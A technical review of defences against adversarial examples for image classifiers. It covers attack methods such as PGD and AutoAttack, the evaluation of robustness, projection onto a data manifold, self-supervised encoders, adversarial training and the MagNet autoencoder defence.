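# Manifold projection and self-supervised encoders as defences against adversarial examples

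## Adversarial examples, image manifolds and self-supervised encoders

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered within a small, fixed limit so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For example, a classifier that correctly identifies a horse in a photograph may label it a ship after someone adds a faint pattern calculated from the classifier's weights, though a person sees no difference between the two pictures. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep networks in 2013. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) point out that it remains an open problem even for thumbnail-sized pictures.

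Two families of defence use what a model can learn from unlabelled images. One moves each input image towards the set of natural images and then classifies the result. The other leaves the image unchanged and classifies features from an encoder, a network trained without class labels to turn images into vectors. Both are easy to test badly, because a defence that only stops the attack software from finding adversarial examples scores as well as one that makes the classifier robust to them.

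### The attacker's problem

Let x be an image, y its correct label and f_θ a classifier with weights θ. The loss L is small when the classifier gives y a high probability and large when it does not. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, an array of the same shape as the image, that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon .$$

The number ε is the perturbation budget. The attacker wants a wrong answer and uses a high loss as a proxy, because the loss varies smoothly with the pixels and raising it lowers the probability of the correct class until another class overtakes it.

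The changes a budget allows depend on the norm. A computer stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and image software usually divides them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any one of these numbers. A budget of ε = 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move each number up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 may end anywhere between 112 and 128. The attacker may change every number in the image. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 of them, and an ℓ∞ attack typically changes nearly all. A perturbation that moves every number by the full 8 steps has a Euclidean length (ℓ2 norm) of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 customary on the same images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, therefore treats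 the ℓ2 setting as the weaker threat.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to look for such a δ. It repeats one update:

$$\delta^{t}=\operatorname{proj}_{S}\Big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here t counts the steps, and δ⁰ is a random starting point within the budget. The gradient ∇L has one entry for each pixel value, and the entry's sign gives the direction in which changing that value raises the loss. Because the update uses only the sign, every value moves by the same step size α. S is the set of permitted perturbations, and proj_S brings the result back into it; in ℓ∞ this means cutting any change larger than ε back to ε. Bartoldson and colleagues take ten steps with α = 2/255 when they generate attacks for training. Eight such steps can move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to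 the other. Ordinary training also follows the gradient of the loss, but it keeps the image fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss.

PGD needs the model's weights to compute gradients. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) makes the usual distinction between white-box attacks, which have full access to the model's internals, and black-box attacks, which typically work from its outputs. White-box access to a defended system must include the defence too, so the attacker knows every component and setting and lacks only the random numbers that the defence draws at test time. This assumption is deliberately strict, because a defence that relies on a secret design fails once the design leaks.

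### What a robustness figure measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the defended system classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The test set is enough to measure clean accuracy exactly, but measuring true robustness would require checking every permitted perturbation of every image, and an attack checks only a few hundred or a few thousand. A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable on that image, but a better attack might also succeed on images where this one failed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure.

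The upper bound that an attack gives can be very loose. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, lists a network with an unusual activation rule (k-winners-take-all) at 18.50% accuracy under its standard attack. One restart of a gradient attack and thirty of a query-based attack lowered that to 7.40%, and an adaptive attack, designed for this defence, left 0.16% on a different model that used the same rule. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof. A small five-layer network on the same leaderboard, with a clean accuracy of 44.73%, is proven robust on 32.24% of test images and classifies 32.64% correctly under attack, so its true robustness lies between those two figures.

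The leaderboard's standard attack is AutoAttack. PGD results depend on the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and poor choices can make a defence look more robust than it is. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore combines four attacks and fixes all their settings. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes and use different losses. The third, FAB, is a white-box search for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that makes up to 5,000 queries per image and uses no gradients, so it is useful against defences that make gradients unreliable. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein attribute many poor evaluations to a lack of variety in the attacks, since most papers relied on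 PGD or something weaker. For an ordinary adversarially trained network, Bartoldson and colleagues report accuracy only about one point higher under a 40-step PGD attack than under AutoAttack.

Matters get harder when a purifier g, a processing step meant to remove the perturbation, sits in front of the classifier f. The system under attack is now f(g(x)), and by the chain rule the gradient that the attacker needs is

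$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y)=J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u L(f(u),y)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

where J_g is the matrix of derivatives of the purifier's output with respect to its input. An attacker who leaves g out obtains perturbations that fool f on raw images, and g may well erase them. A test of that sort measures protection against someone who does not know that the defence exists.

Including g is sometimes difficult. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, and a purifier that adds random noise gives a different gradient at each call. Obfuscated gradients are gradients that a defence makes missing, wrong, random or numerically useless. Standard remedies include BPDA, which runs the real defence forwards but computes gradients through a simple differentiable substitute, and EOT, which averages gradients over many random draws. Wang's defence contains a discrete selection step that causes this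 kind of problem. The paper warns that a naive test would overstate the defence's robustness, so it attacks the defence through several differentiable surrogates, including the base classifier.

An attack computed on a surrogate model can be stronger than one computed on the full network. RobustBench lists a network that adds a block to an existing robust model and has 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Perturbations computed on the existing model alone reduce the full network's accuracy to 64.20%. A careful evaluator runs both kinds of attack and keeps the worst result for each image.

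The leaderboard's entry rules avoid part of this trouble. According to the project description that Ecosyste.ms mirrors, they bar randomness and optimisation loops because defences with these features often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. The maintainers also invite adaptive attacks wherever AutoAttack flags a likely overestimate, as the abstract of *RobustBench* (2021) explains. Many purifiers break the rules because they draw noise or run a search for each image. Their published figures come from their developers and from researchers who later attacked them, using attacks of widely varying strength.

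### Natural images as a manifold

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A point chosen at random looks like static. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space, and only some small changes to a photograph produce another plausible one, such as a change in the light, a turn of a horse's head or a slight movement of the camera. The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that natural inputs lie on or near a set with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Mathematicians call a smooth set of this kind a manifold, and the term "data manifold" is in common use, although nobody has shown that the set of natural images is smooth or connected.

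The hypothesis suggests both a diagnosis and a cure. Training constrains a classifier only near the manifold, where the training images are. Its behaviour elsewhere is largely an accident of architecture and initialisation, and with 3,072 numbers to adjust an attacker has a great many directions that lead elsewhere. If adversarial examples mostly lie off the manifold, the remedy is to put an unusual input back among natural ones before classifying it:

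$$g(x')=\arg\min_{z\in M}\|x'-z\|$$

where M is the manifold and x′ the incoming image. Nobody has M itself. Defences of this type differ mainly in the learned model that stands in for it.

Even a perfect projection onto M would not guarantee a correct classification. Suppose that the original image x lies on M and that the attacker moves it to x′ = x + δ, where δ has norm at most ε. If the projection uses the same norm, it sends x′ to a point of M that is no farther from x′ than x is. That point is therefore within ε of x′ and, by the triangle inequality, within 2ε of x. But it need not be x itself, so the system is sure to be right only if the classifier is right at every point of M that the projection could reach. Projection also leaves unchanged any adversarial example that already lies on M.

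The defence therefore depends on whether real attacks leave the manifold. Wang lists three other explanations from the literature for why attacks work: the local linearity of networks, their reliance on "non-robust" features, and their poor generalisation outside the training distribution. The last fits the case for projection well, but the theory of non-robust features fits it badly. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, summarise that theory as saying that classifiers rely on both stable and fragile patterns, all of which help to identify the class, and that attacks manipulate the fragile ones. If such patterns occur in real photographs, a faithful model of natural images will include them, and projecting an image onto that model will leave in place the ones an attacker has added.

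### Encoders trained without class labels

A self-supervised encoder learns from a task built from the data itself, and it outputs a feature vector for each image. To obtain a classifier, one then trains a linear probe, which is a linear classifier on top of the features, while keeping the encoder's weights fixed. Only this last step uses labels, and it takes comparatively little compute.

In contrastive learning the task is to recognise two versions of the same picture. SimCLR, a well-known example, makes two views of each image by random cropping, recolouring and blurring, and minimises

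$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\operatorname{sim}(z_i,z_i^{+})/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\operatorname{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here z_i is the vector for one view, z_i⁺ is the vector for its partner, and sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The constant τ sets how sharply the loss separates near from far, and the sum runs over all the other views in the batch. The numerator draws partners together, and the denominator pushes different images apart. Without the denominator, the encoder could minimise the loss by giving every image the same vector, a failure called collapse.

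DINO learns by self-distillation, without comparing different images. Two copies of one network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same image, and training adjusts the student to match the teacher's output. The teacher receives no gradient; its weights are a slow moving average of the student's. This asymmetry, along with adjustments that stop the teacher's output from becoming uniform or settling on a single value, prevents collapse.

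Masked autoencoding hides most of an image, commonly three quarters of its patches, and trains an encoder and a decoder together to reconstruct the missing pixels from the visible ones. It discards the decoder after training.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, applies contrastive learning to images and text. Its image encoder and text encoder learn from captioned pictures to place each picture's vector close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. CLIP can then classify an image without a probe, by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest. It is self-supervised only in a broad sense, because although nobody assigned class labels to the training images, people wrote the captions, which often name the thing in the picture.

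Such features might resist attack for two reasons. Contrastive learning and self-distillation train explicitly for features that stay the same when the crop or colours change, so a small perturbation might also change them little. Training without class labels also removes the reward for learning faint patterns that are useful only for predicting a label, and Çağatan and colleagues cite work in which non-robust features proved less useful to contrastive and masked-image models. Neither reason is conclusive. An encoder's features can stay the same under every distortion it met in training and still change sharply under a worst-case perturbation, in a direction that no random distortion would hit. Contrastive learning may even make features less robust, because it spreads them evenly over a sphere and pushes apart some pairs of images that show the same kind of thing.

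Çağatan and colleagues compared seven self-supervised encoders with a supervised one on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, all with the same architecture. Averaged over their attacks, the accuracy of MoCoV3, a contrastive model, fell from 74.6% to 40.5%, and that of the supervised network from 76.1% to 34.5%. They conclude that self-supervised models are generally more robust, but in their table DINO ended at 34.2% and SwAV, which groups features into clusters, at 32.6%, both a little below the supervised network. The averages also include universal perturbations, which apply a single pattern to every image and are weaker than attacks fitted to each one. All eight models still lost close to half of their accuracy or more.

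### Adversarial training as the yardstick

The defence to beat is adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed images generated against its current weights. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

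The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately for each batch of images. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images PGD finds. For continuously differentiable functions, Danskin's theorem guarantees that following the gradient at the worst perturbation lowers the two-level objective. The method needs labels, and with ten PGD steps per batch, a training step takes about nine times as much compute as a normal one. But it adds nothing in front of the classifier for an attacker to bypass, and the classifier's gradients are usually informative, so its robustness figures have tended to hold up in later tests.

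The table gives the main reference points for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, from RobustBench as of April 2026. MeanSparse modifies the activations of the leading network after training.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Lowest known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Best entry from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
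| MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

The 2023 entry once led the leaderboard and is now fourth. The best standing figures are 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack with BPDA lowered that by two points. Bunzel, who counted the same 98 defended models in July 2026, still gives the uncorrected figure as the highest. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack for a different network design. Both would be records, but they are the team's own measurements and the leaderboard does not list the model.

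How much clean accuracy a defended model loses depends on which undefended model it is compared with. The leader is only about a point below the undefended network in the table, but nearly six points below the best undefended classifiers, which reach 99.5%. Bunzel finds that defended models in this category average 7.6 points lower than undefended ones with the same or a closely related architecture.

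The leader's score also depends partly on generative modelling. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it on 300 million synthetic images, and the generators they worked with include diffusion models, which some purifiers also use as projectors. Both approaches therefore use a learned model of natural images, the leader during training and the purifiers at test time.

100% isn't a realistic target at this budget either, because a change of eight colour steps is sometimes enough to alter what a 32-pixel-wide image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws that predict robustness from model size, data and data quality, and these level off near 90%. From a small study with human volunteers, they estimated that people also level off near 90%, because roughly a tenth of the images that AutoAttack produced against their best network no longer matched their labels.

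## Projection onto a flat subspace, worked in numbers

The simplest data manifold is flat, and with a linear classifier we can calculate exactly how much projection helps and harms. Suppose that all natural inputs lie on a k-dimensional subspace of a D-dimensional space. The classifier computes the score w·x, where w is a vector of D weights, and chooses one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The defence replaces each input x with the nearest point of the subspace, Px, where P = UUᵀ and the columns of U are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.

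### What projection does to the gradient

Because P is symmetric, it can move from the input to the weights:

$$w\cdot(Px)=(Pw)\cdot x$$

The defended system is therefore also a linear classifier, with weights Pw, so the attacker's gradient changes from w to Pw. The projection removes the component of w orthogonal to the subspace.

A perturbation of Euclidean length ε changes the score w·x by at most ε‖w‖, with the largest change when it is parallel to w. The smallest perturbation that brings a point with score s > 0 to the decision boundary therefore has length s/‖w‖ without the defence and s/‖Pw‖ with it. Suppose the parts of w inside and outside the subspace have lengths 1 and 3, so that ‖Pw‖ = 1 and ‖w‖ = √10 ≈ 3.16. A point with score 1 is then 0.32 from the boundary without projection and 1.0 with it. Clean accuracy stays the same because natural inputs already lie on the subspace and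 P leaves them unchanged.

This gain is real, because the attacker knows P, the gradient Pw is exact, and no perturbation shorter than 1.0 can flip the point, so 1.0 is the true distance. A careless test would still exaggerate the gain. The shortest perturbation that flips the point for the undefended classifier is −w/10. Its part inside the subspace lowers the score by only 0.1, and its part outside, which the projection removes, lowers it by 0.9. A tester who reuses this direction against the defended system must stretch it to length 3.16 to flip the point, and would report about three times the true distance.

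Training does not change the outside part of w, because the gradient of the loss with respect to w for each training example is a multiple of x, which lies in the subspace. The outside part therefore keeps its random starting value unless some other rule, such as weight decay, shrinks it. If all weights start with the same spread, the outside part is initially √((D − k)/k) times as long as the inside part, or 7.8 times for k = 50 and D = 3,072. With a linear classifier, deleting the outside part from the weights once would make the projection step unnecessary. Similarly, *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that training a small nonlinear network on data from a subspace can leave it with a large gradient perpendicular to that subspace. The guaranteed size of this gradient grows with the share of directions that the data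 leave unused.

The guarantee holds only for the ℓ2 norm. Most image benchmarks use the ℓ∞ norm, under which the budget needed to flip the classification of a point with score s is s divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Orthogonal projection can increase that sum, which makes the classifier easier to attack. Suppose an image has two pixels, the weights are (1, 0), and the data lie on the line through the origin and (2, 1). Projection changes the weights to (0.8, 0.4), whose sum is 1.2, so the ℓ∞ budget needed to flip a point with score 1 falls slightly, from 1 to 0.83.

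### Random noise and a deliberate attacker

Testing with random noise makes projection look much better than it is. Random noise is spread evenly over all D directions, so projection onto a k-dimensional subspace keeps only about √(k/D) of its length. For k = 50 and D = 3,072 that is 12.8%. A developer who tests the defence this way would conclude that it removes about seven eighths of any disturbance.

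An attacker puts the whole perturbation budget inside the subspace, where projection removes none of it. In the example above, a perturbation of length 1 along −Pw lowers the defended score by 1, while random noise of the same length typically moves it by 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. Robustness to noise is therefore very weak evidence of robustness to attack, both here and for any purifier tested mainly on random corruption.

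### The price of a discarded feature

So far, the directions outside the subspace have held no information, which is rarely true of natural images. A direction in which images vary only slightly may still help to identify the class, but a low-dimensional model of the data will probably leave it out.

Suppose that an input has two independent features with normal distributions and that the two classes are equally common. Feature A has class means of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the classes overlap heavily. Feature B has class means of +0.1 and −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02. It varies little, but its class means lie ten standard deviations apart. For a linear classifier with weights w, the accuracy under an ℓ2 budget ε is

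$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}\right)$$

where μ = (1, 0.1) holds the means of the positive class, Σ is the diagonal matrix of the two variances and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

On clean data, the best weight for each feature is its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1 for A and 0.1/0.0004 = 250 for B. The average score is then 1 + 25 = 26, with a standard deviation of √26 ≈ 5.1. The average is 5.1 standard deviations above the decision boundary, so the classifier errs about twice in ten million cases. But the weight vector has length 250, so an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can lower the score by 50. This reduces the average from 26 to −24 and accuracy to about 0%.

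Projection onto A removes B, giving an accuracy of Φ(1) = 84.1% on clean data and Φ(0.8) = 78.8% at a budget of 0.2. Projecting onto the direction of greatest variance would give almost exactly this projection, because A accounts for 99.5% of the total variance. The table also includes other budgets and a linear classifier with weights of 1 for A and 0.58 for B, which give the highest accuracy at a budget of 0.2.

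| ℓ2 budget | A and B, best on clean data | A alone | A and a little of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 84.1% | 85.5% |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| 0.1 | 57.8% | 81.6% | 82.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.0% | 78.8% | 79.6% |

When the attack budget is below about 0.085, the classifier that uses both features is more accurate than A alone even under attack, so removing B only lowers accuracy. Above that, removing B helps. At a budget of 0.2, for example, an attacker can turn a typical value of B for one class into a typical value for the other. But the classifier in the last column, which uses the weights that adversarial training at a budget of 0.2 is meant to find, is more accurate than A alone in every row. Adversarial training can reduce a fragile feature's weight by the right amount, whereas a projection fixed in advance either keeps the feature or drops it.

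### On-manifold inseparability

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, use nearly the same setup. They call high-variance features "on-manifold" and low-variance features "off-manifold", even when the latter are useful. In their example, a classifier must separate birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird, and only the presence of a beak tells them apart. As with features A and B, fully separating the classes requires the off-manifold feature.

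At a budget of 0.2, even the optimal classifier in the two-feature example is fragile, because the class means of B are only 0.2 apart. Haldar and colleagues instead consider perturbations small enough that a fully trained classifier would resist them, and they argue that ordinary training stops too soon. Gradient descent uses one step size in all directions, and the high-variance direction, where the loss curves most sharply, limits that step. The low-variance weights therefore learn slowly. For logistic regression and a two-layer linear network, Haldar and colleagues' bound on the number of steps these weights need contains the factor (σ∥/σ⊥)², the squared ratio of the large standard deviation to the small one. For A and B the factor would be 2,500.

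Such a delay could go unnoticed on clean data. In the table, a classifier that has reached only a tenth of the best weight on B is still 99.9% accurate on clean data. At a budget of 0.05, it scores 97.8% instead of 99.6%, which is about five times as many errors. Under the same theory, adversarial training works because perturbed examples spread the data out in the thin directions, which brings the two standard deviations closer together and speeds up learning there.

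If under-training is the cause, projection is the wrong fix, because it deletes the feature that the classifier should have learned better. Consistent with this, Haldar and colleagues cite earlier findings that reducing data to its directions of greatest variance, using principal component analysis, did not make models more robust in practice.

Their own experiments are harder to accept. They trained ordinary networks on unaltered images long after the loss had reached almost zero, and robust accuracy kept rising. On CIFAR-10, after 4,000 passes through the data, they report about 60% at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, well above the 44.04% that Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network keeps under AutoAttack. But they attacked their networks with PGD, and a network trained for so long can be so confident that its loss gradients round to zero, which leaves PGD without a direction to follow. The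 rise may be partly genuine, but confirming that would require a test with AutoAttack's other losses and its gradient-free search. The same networks with batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales activations, gained nothing from the extra training.

### From flat subspaces to curved manifolds

On a smooth curved manifold, the linear calculation still holds for very small perturbations. Near a point x on the manifold, nearest-point projection behaves like orthogonal projection onto the tangent plane at x, so it removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to that plane. The matrix P now depends on x.

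Larger perturbations can exploit a manifold's curvature. If the manifold is a circle of radius 1, an attacker who can move a point a straight-line distance of 0.5 can turn it by 29° while staying on the circle, or by 30° after projection if they leave it. With a budget of 1, staying on the circle yields 60°, but leaving it reaches the centre, which is equally far from every point of the circle, so the slightest further nudge decides where the projection lands. Projection onto a curved set can therefore amplify a perturbation, whereas orthogonal projection onto a flat subspace never does. The general guarantee that the result lies within 2ε of the original allows this, since the opposite side of the circle is 2 away.

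How much this matters for images depends on how much the manifold curves over distances the size of the perturbation budget and how close its separate parts are. Nobody knows either for natural images. A purifier also uses a learned approximation of the projection, and its derivative can stretch directions that a true projection would leave unchanged.

### How much of image space a class fills

Real networks also differ from the linear example in that their class regions can have almost any shape. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured how widely these regions spread. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. They sample it by starting from an image of uniform random noise and following the gradient that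 raises the class probability, keeping pixel values between 0 and 1, until the probability exceeds 0.9.

They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the eigenvalues λ of the samples' covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

If the variance is spread equally over m directions and is zero in the rest, the ratio is m. The other estimate compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. This estimate is too low when samples are scarce, so it is treated as a lower bound for the networks.

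The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for natural images of a single class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the images. Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, the network confidently assigns a class to exponentially many images in which a person would see only static. Salvatore and colleagues call this "exponential misalignment" and propose it as the origin of adversarial examples, because a set that fills nearly all of image space must pass close to every image.

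A flat model supports the reasoning. The squared distance between two random points in the cube of possible images averages D/6, which is 512 for CIFAR-10. If one of the points is the centre of a flat d-dimensional set, the part of the squared distance perpendicular to the set averages (D − d)/6, by the same arithmetic that gave √(k/D) for random noise. This is 509 for d = 20 and 2 for d = 3,060. Salvatore and colleagues use ellipsoids, whose limited size adds a second term to the squared distance. In their simulation, it falls from about 500 to about 50 as d rises to 3,072.

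Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from RobustBench, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although no network was trained to have a low dimension. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. The relation is far from proportional. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy had ratios from 1,397 (dogs) to 3,016 (frogs). In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the ratios for horses, dogs and deer were between 80 and 140, and samples from those classes were recognisable as those animals. CLIP did no better than the undefended classifier. At its full input size of 150,528 values, its ratio exceeded 135,000, and a nonsense caption gave about the same result as "a photo of a bedroom".

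The correlation doesn't establish the cause, and the measurement has three weaknesses. First, for any continuous classifier, every image above the threshold has a small neighbourhood that is also above it, so the set strictly has all 3,072 dimensions whether or not the network is robust. Second, the participation ratio describes how evenly the samples spread, and the samples begin as noise that already spreads evenly in every direction. If the nearest confident image is only a short step away, the finished samples keep that even spread and the ratio is high, so the ratio and the distance may measure the same thing. Third, the threshold is fixed, but robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60–70%, while undefended ones often exceed 95%. An image therefore has to be much more extreme to reach 0.9 in a robust network.

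The low figure for natural images also does not mean that a projector could keep ten directions and discard the rest. For features A and B, the participation ratio is about 1.01, even though B nearly decides the class by itself. Salvatore and colleagues also doubt that leaving the manifold fully explains adversarial examples, because other researchers have found some on the manifold of a generative model.

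### Input dimension and superposition

A rival account attributes adversarial examples to the number of input values. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost all of the volume lies close to the boundary of any large region. According to some theorems, every classifier must have adversarial examples if each class spreads smoothly through the space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked that condition on three image collections and found that each class occupies a share of the space that shrinks at least exponentially as the resolution rises. The theorems' minimum probability of an adversarial example then falls below zero, so they give no guarantee for real images.

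Experiments still showed the effect. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues scaled the same pictures to widths from 64 to 400 pixels, trained 192 networks and measured the mean squared change per value at which 90% of attacks succeeded. For the most robust network at each size, the required change fell by a factor of about 6 for classifying food photographs and more than 20 for identifying which image generator had made a picture.

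Measured as Euclidean length, the perturbation required on the food photographs grew from about 2.0 to 5.2, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. A classifier that first shrank every image to 64 pixels would need the same change per value at every size, so its Euclidean distance would grow about sixfold. The networks did worse than that, which suggests that they respond to directions that the extra pixels added. A projector could in principle remove changes along such directions. Input dimension cannot be the whole explanation, because the CIFAR-10 networks that Salvatore and colleagues compared all take 3,072 values, yet their robust accuracy ranges from 0% to over 70%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry or network architecture causes the trend.

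In the superposition account, adversarial vulnerability comes from how a network represents features. A layer with n units can represent more than n features if only a few are active at a time, but their directions cannot all be perpendicular. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes how an attacker could use the overlap. If feature i overlaps a target feature by a small amount εᵢ, activating feature i by δᵢ also changes the target by δᵢεᵢ. The network learns to suppress occasional small disturbances, but an attacker can activate many features so that the terms δᵢεᵢ have the same sign and add up to a large change.

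Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased the number stored per unit, and vulnerability rose with it, except for a dip at one arrangement of features. Adversarial training lowered the number stored. They could therefore intervene in both directions in the toy networks, whereas the evidence from the 18 CIFAR-10 networks is a correlation. In ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, they could only change robustness and observe a proxy for the number of features stored, which was the error of a second network that reconstructs each layer's activity from a few active features. The error was lower in more robust models. PGD images also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean ones in the last group of layers.

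Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found in synthetic settings that superposition is enough to create vulnerability, and that PGD finds perturbations close to those the overlaps predict. They present this explanation as a complement to others. The case is weaker for deep networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the deep-network analysis correlates attacks on the input with overlaps at the final classification layer, without recovering the features in between. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody can yet change superposition directly in a real model, so how much of the vulnerability it causes is unknown.

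If superposition is a main cause of adversarial examples, how well projection can defend against them depends on which features an attacker has to combine. Natural images activate few features at once, so a good model of these images might reject an input that faintly activates hundreds of unrelated features. But it would have no basis for rejecting a combination that also occurs in real photographs.

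## Autoencoders as projectors: MagNet and its successors

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. An encoder turns the image x into a code, and a decoder turns the code back into an image, ae(x). Training needs no labels, because it only minimises the squared difference between x and ae(x), averaged over the training images. An autoencoder trained only on clean images learns to reproduce those well, but training does not teach it to reproduce other images well. Its output can therefore serve as an approximate projection of the input onto the data manifold.

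The code is usually shorter than the image. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey, gives 10 or 50 numbers as examples for MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels each. If the encoder and decoder are linear, the best code of k numbers is equivalent to orthogonal projection onto the k directions of greatest variance, so the calculations for a flat subspace apply. A nonlinear autoencoder can replace the flat subspace with a curved surface that follows the data.

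### What a narrow code discards

An autoencoder with a short code has to discard some of the image, and training it on squared error determines which parts it keeps. If a bird's beak covers four pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, it accounts for 12 of the image's 3,072 numbers. A reconstruction that misses each of those 12 by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, has lost the beak, but this adds only 12 × 0.3² ≈ 1.1 to the squared error. Making the whole picture five colour steps too bright, which hardly anyone would notice, adds about 1.2. Training therefore favours codes that preserve the brightness over codes that preserve the beak.

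A perturbation that uses the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 everywhere has a squared length of about 3.0. This is more than the beak's, so an autoencoder cannot use size to remove the perturbation and keep the beak. It has to model natural images well enough to reproduce beaks but not the perturbation. Making the code narrower removes more of the perturbation, but also more of the beak.

### MagNet

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) put autoencoders in front of an unmodified classifier and trained them without adversarial examples. A detector first computes the reconstruction error ‖x − ae(x)‖ and rejects the image if the error exceeds a threshold. Meng and Chen set the threshold on clean validation images so that each such detector wrongly rejects at most 0.1% of them on MNIST and 0.5% on CIFAR-10.

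For CIFAR-10, MagNet adds two detectors that use the classifier. Each runs the classifier on the input x and its reconstruction ae(x), and rejects the input if the two sets of class probabilities differ too much, since reconstructing a natural image should hardly change its classification. Very confident predictions of the same class look almost identical, so the detectors first flatten the probabilities by dividing the classifier's raw scores by 10 or 40.

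If no detector flags x, a reformer replaces it with ae(x), which the classifier then labels. The detectors are meant to catch large perturbations, which leave a large reconstruction error, and the reformer to repair small ones, which leave the image close to the manifold. To make the defence unpredictable, Meng and Chen trained eight autoencoders together, with a loss term that encouraged them to differ, and picked one at random as the reformer at test time.

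MagNet lowered clean accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. Against ten attacks computed on the undefended classifier, it scored at least 92.0% on MNIST and 76.3% on CIFAR-10. Some scores exceed the clean accuracy, such as 99.9% against a one-step gradient attack on CIFAR-10, because rejecting an adversarial example counts as correct.

MagNet's autoencoders are less like projectors than the theory suggests. The MNIST autoencoder's narrowest layer has 588 values for a 784-pixel image. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder has three small convolutional layers at full resolution and no bottleneck. It learned to remove weak random noise from images, so it is closer to a denoising filter.

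### The grey-box claim

MagNet's claimed robustness depends on what the attacker knows. Meng and Chen always assume that the attacker knows the classifier and its parameters. In their grey-box setting, the attacker also knows the defence's structure, hyper-parameters and training set, but not its trained parameters. They claim about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in this setting. They don't claim robustness against a white-box attacker, who fooled the reformer every time.

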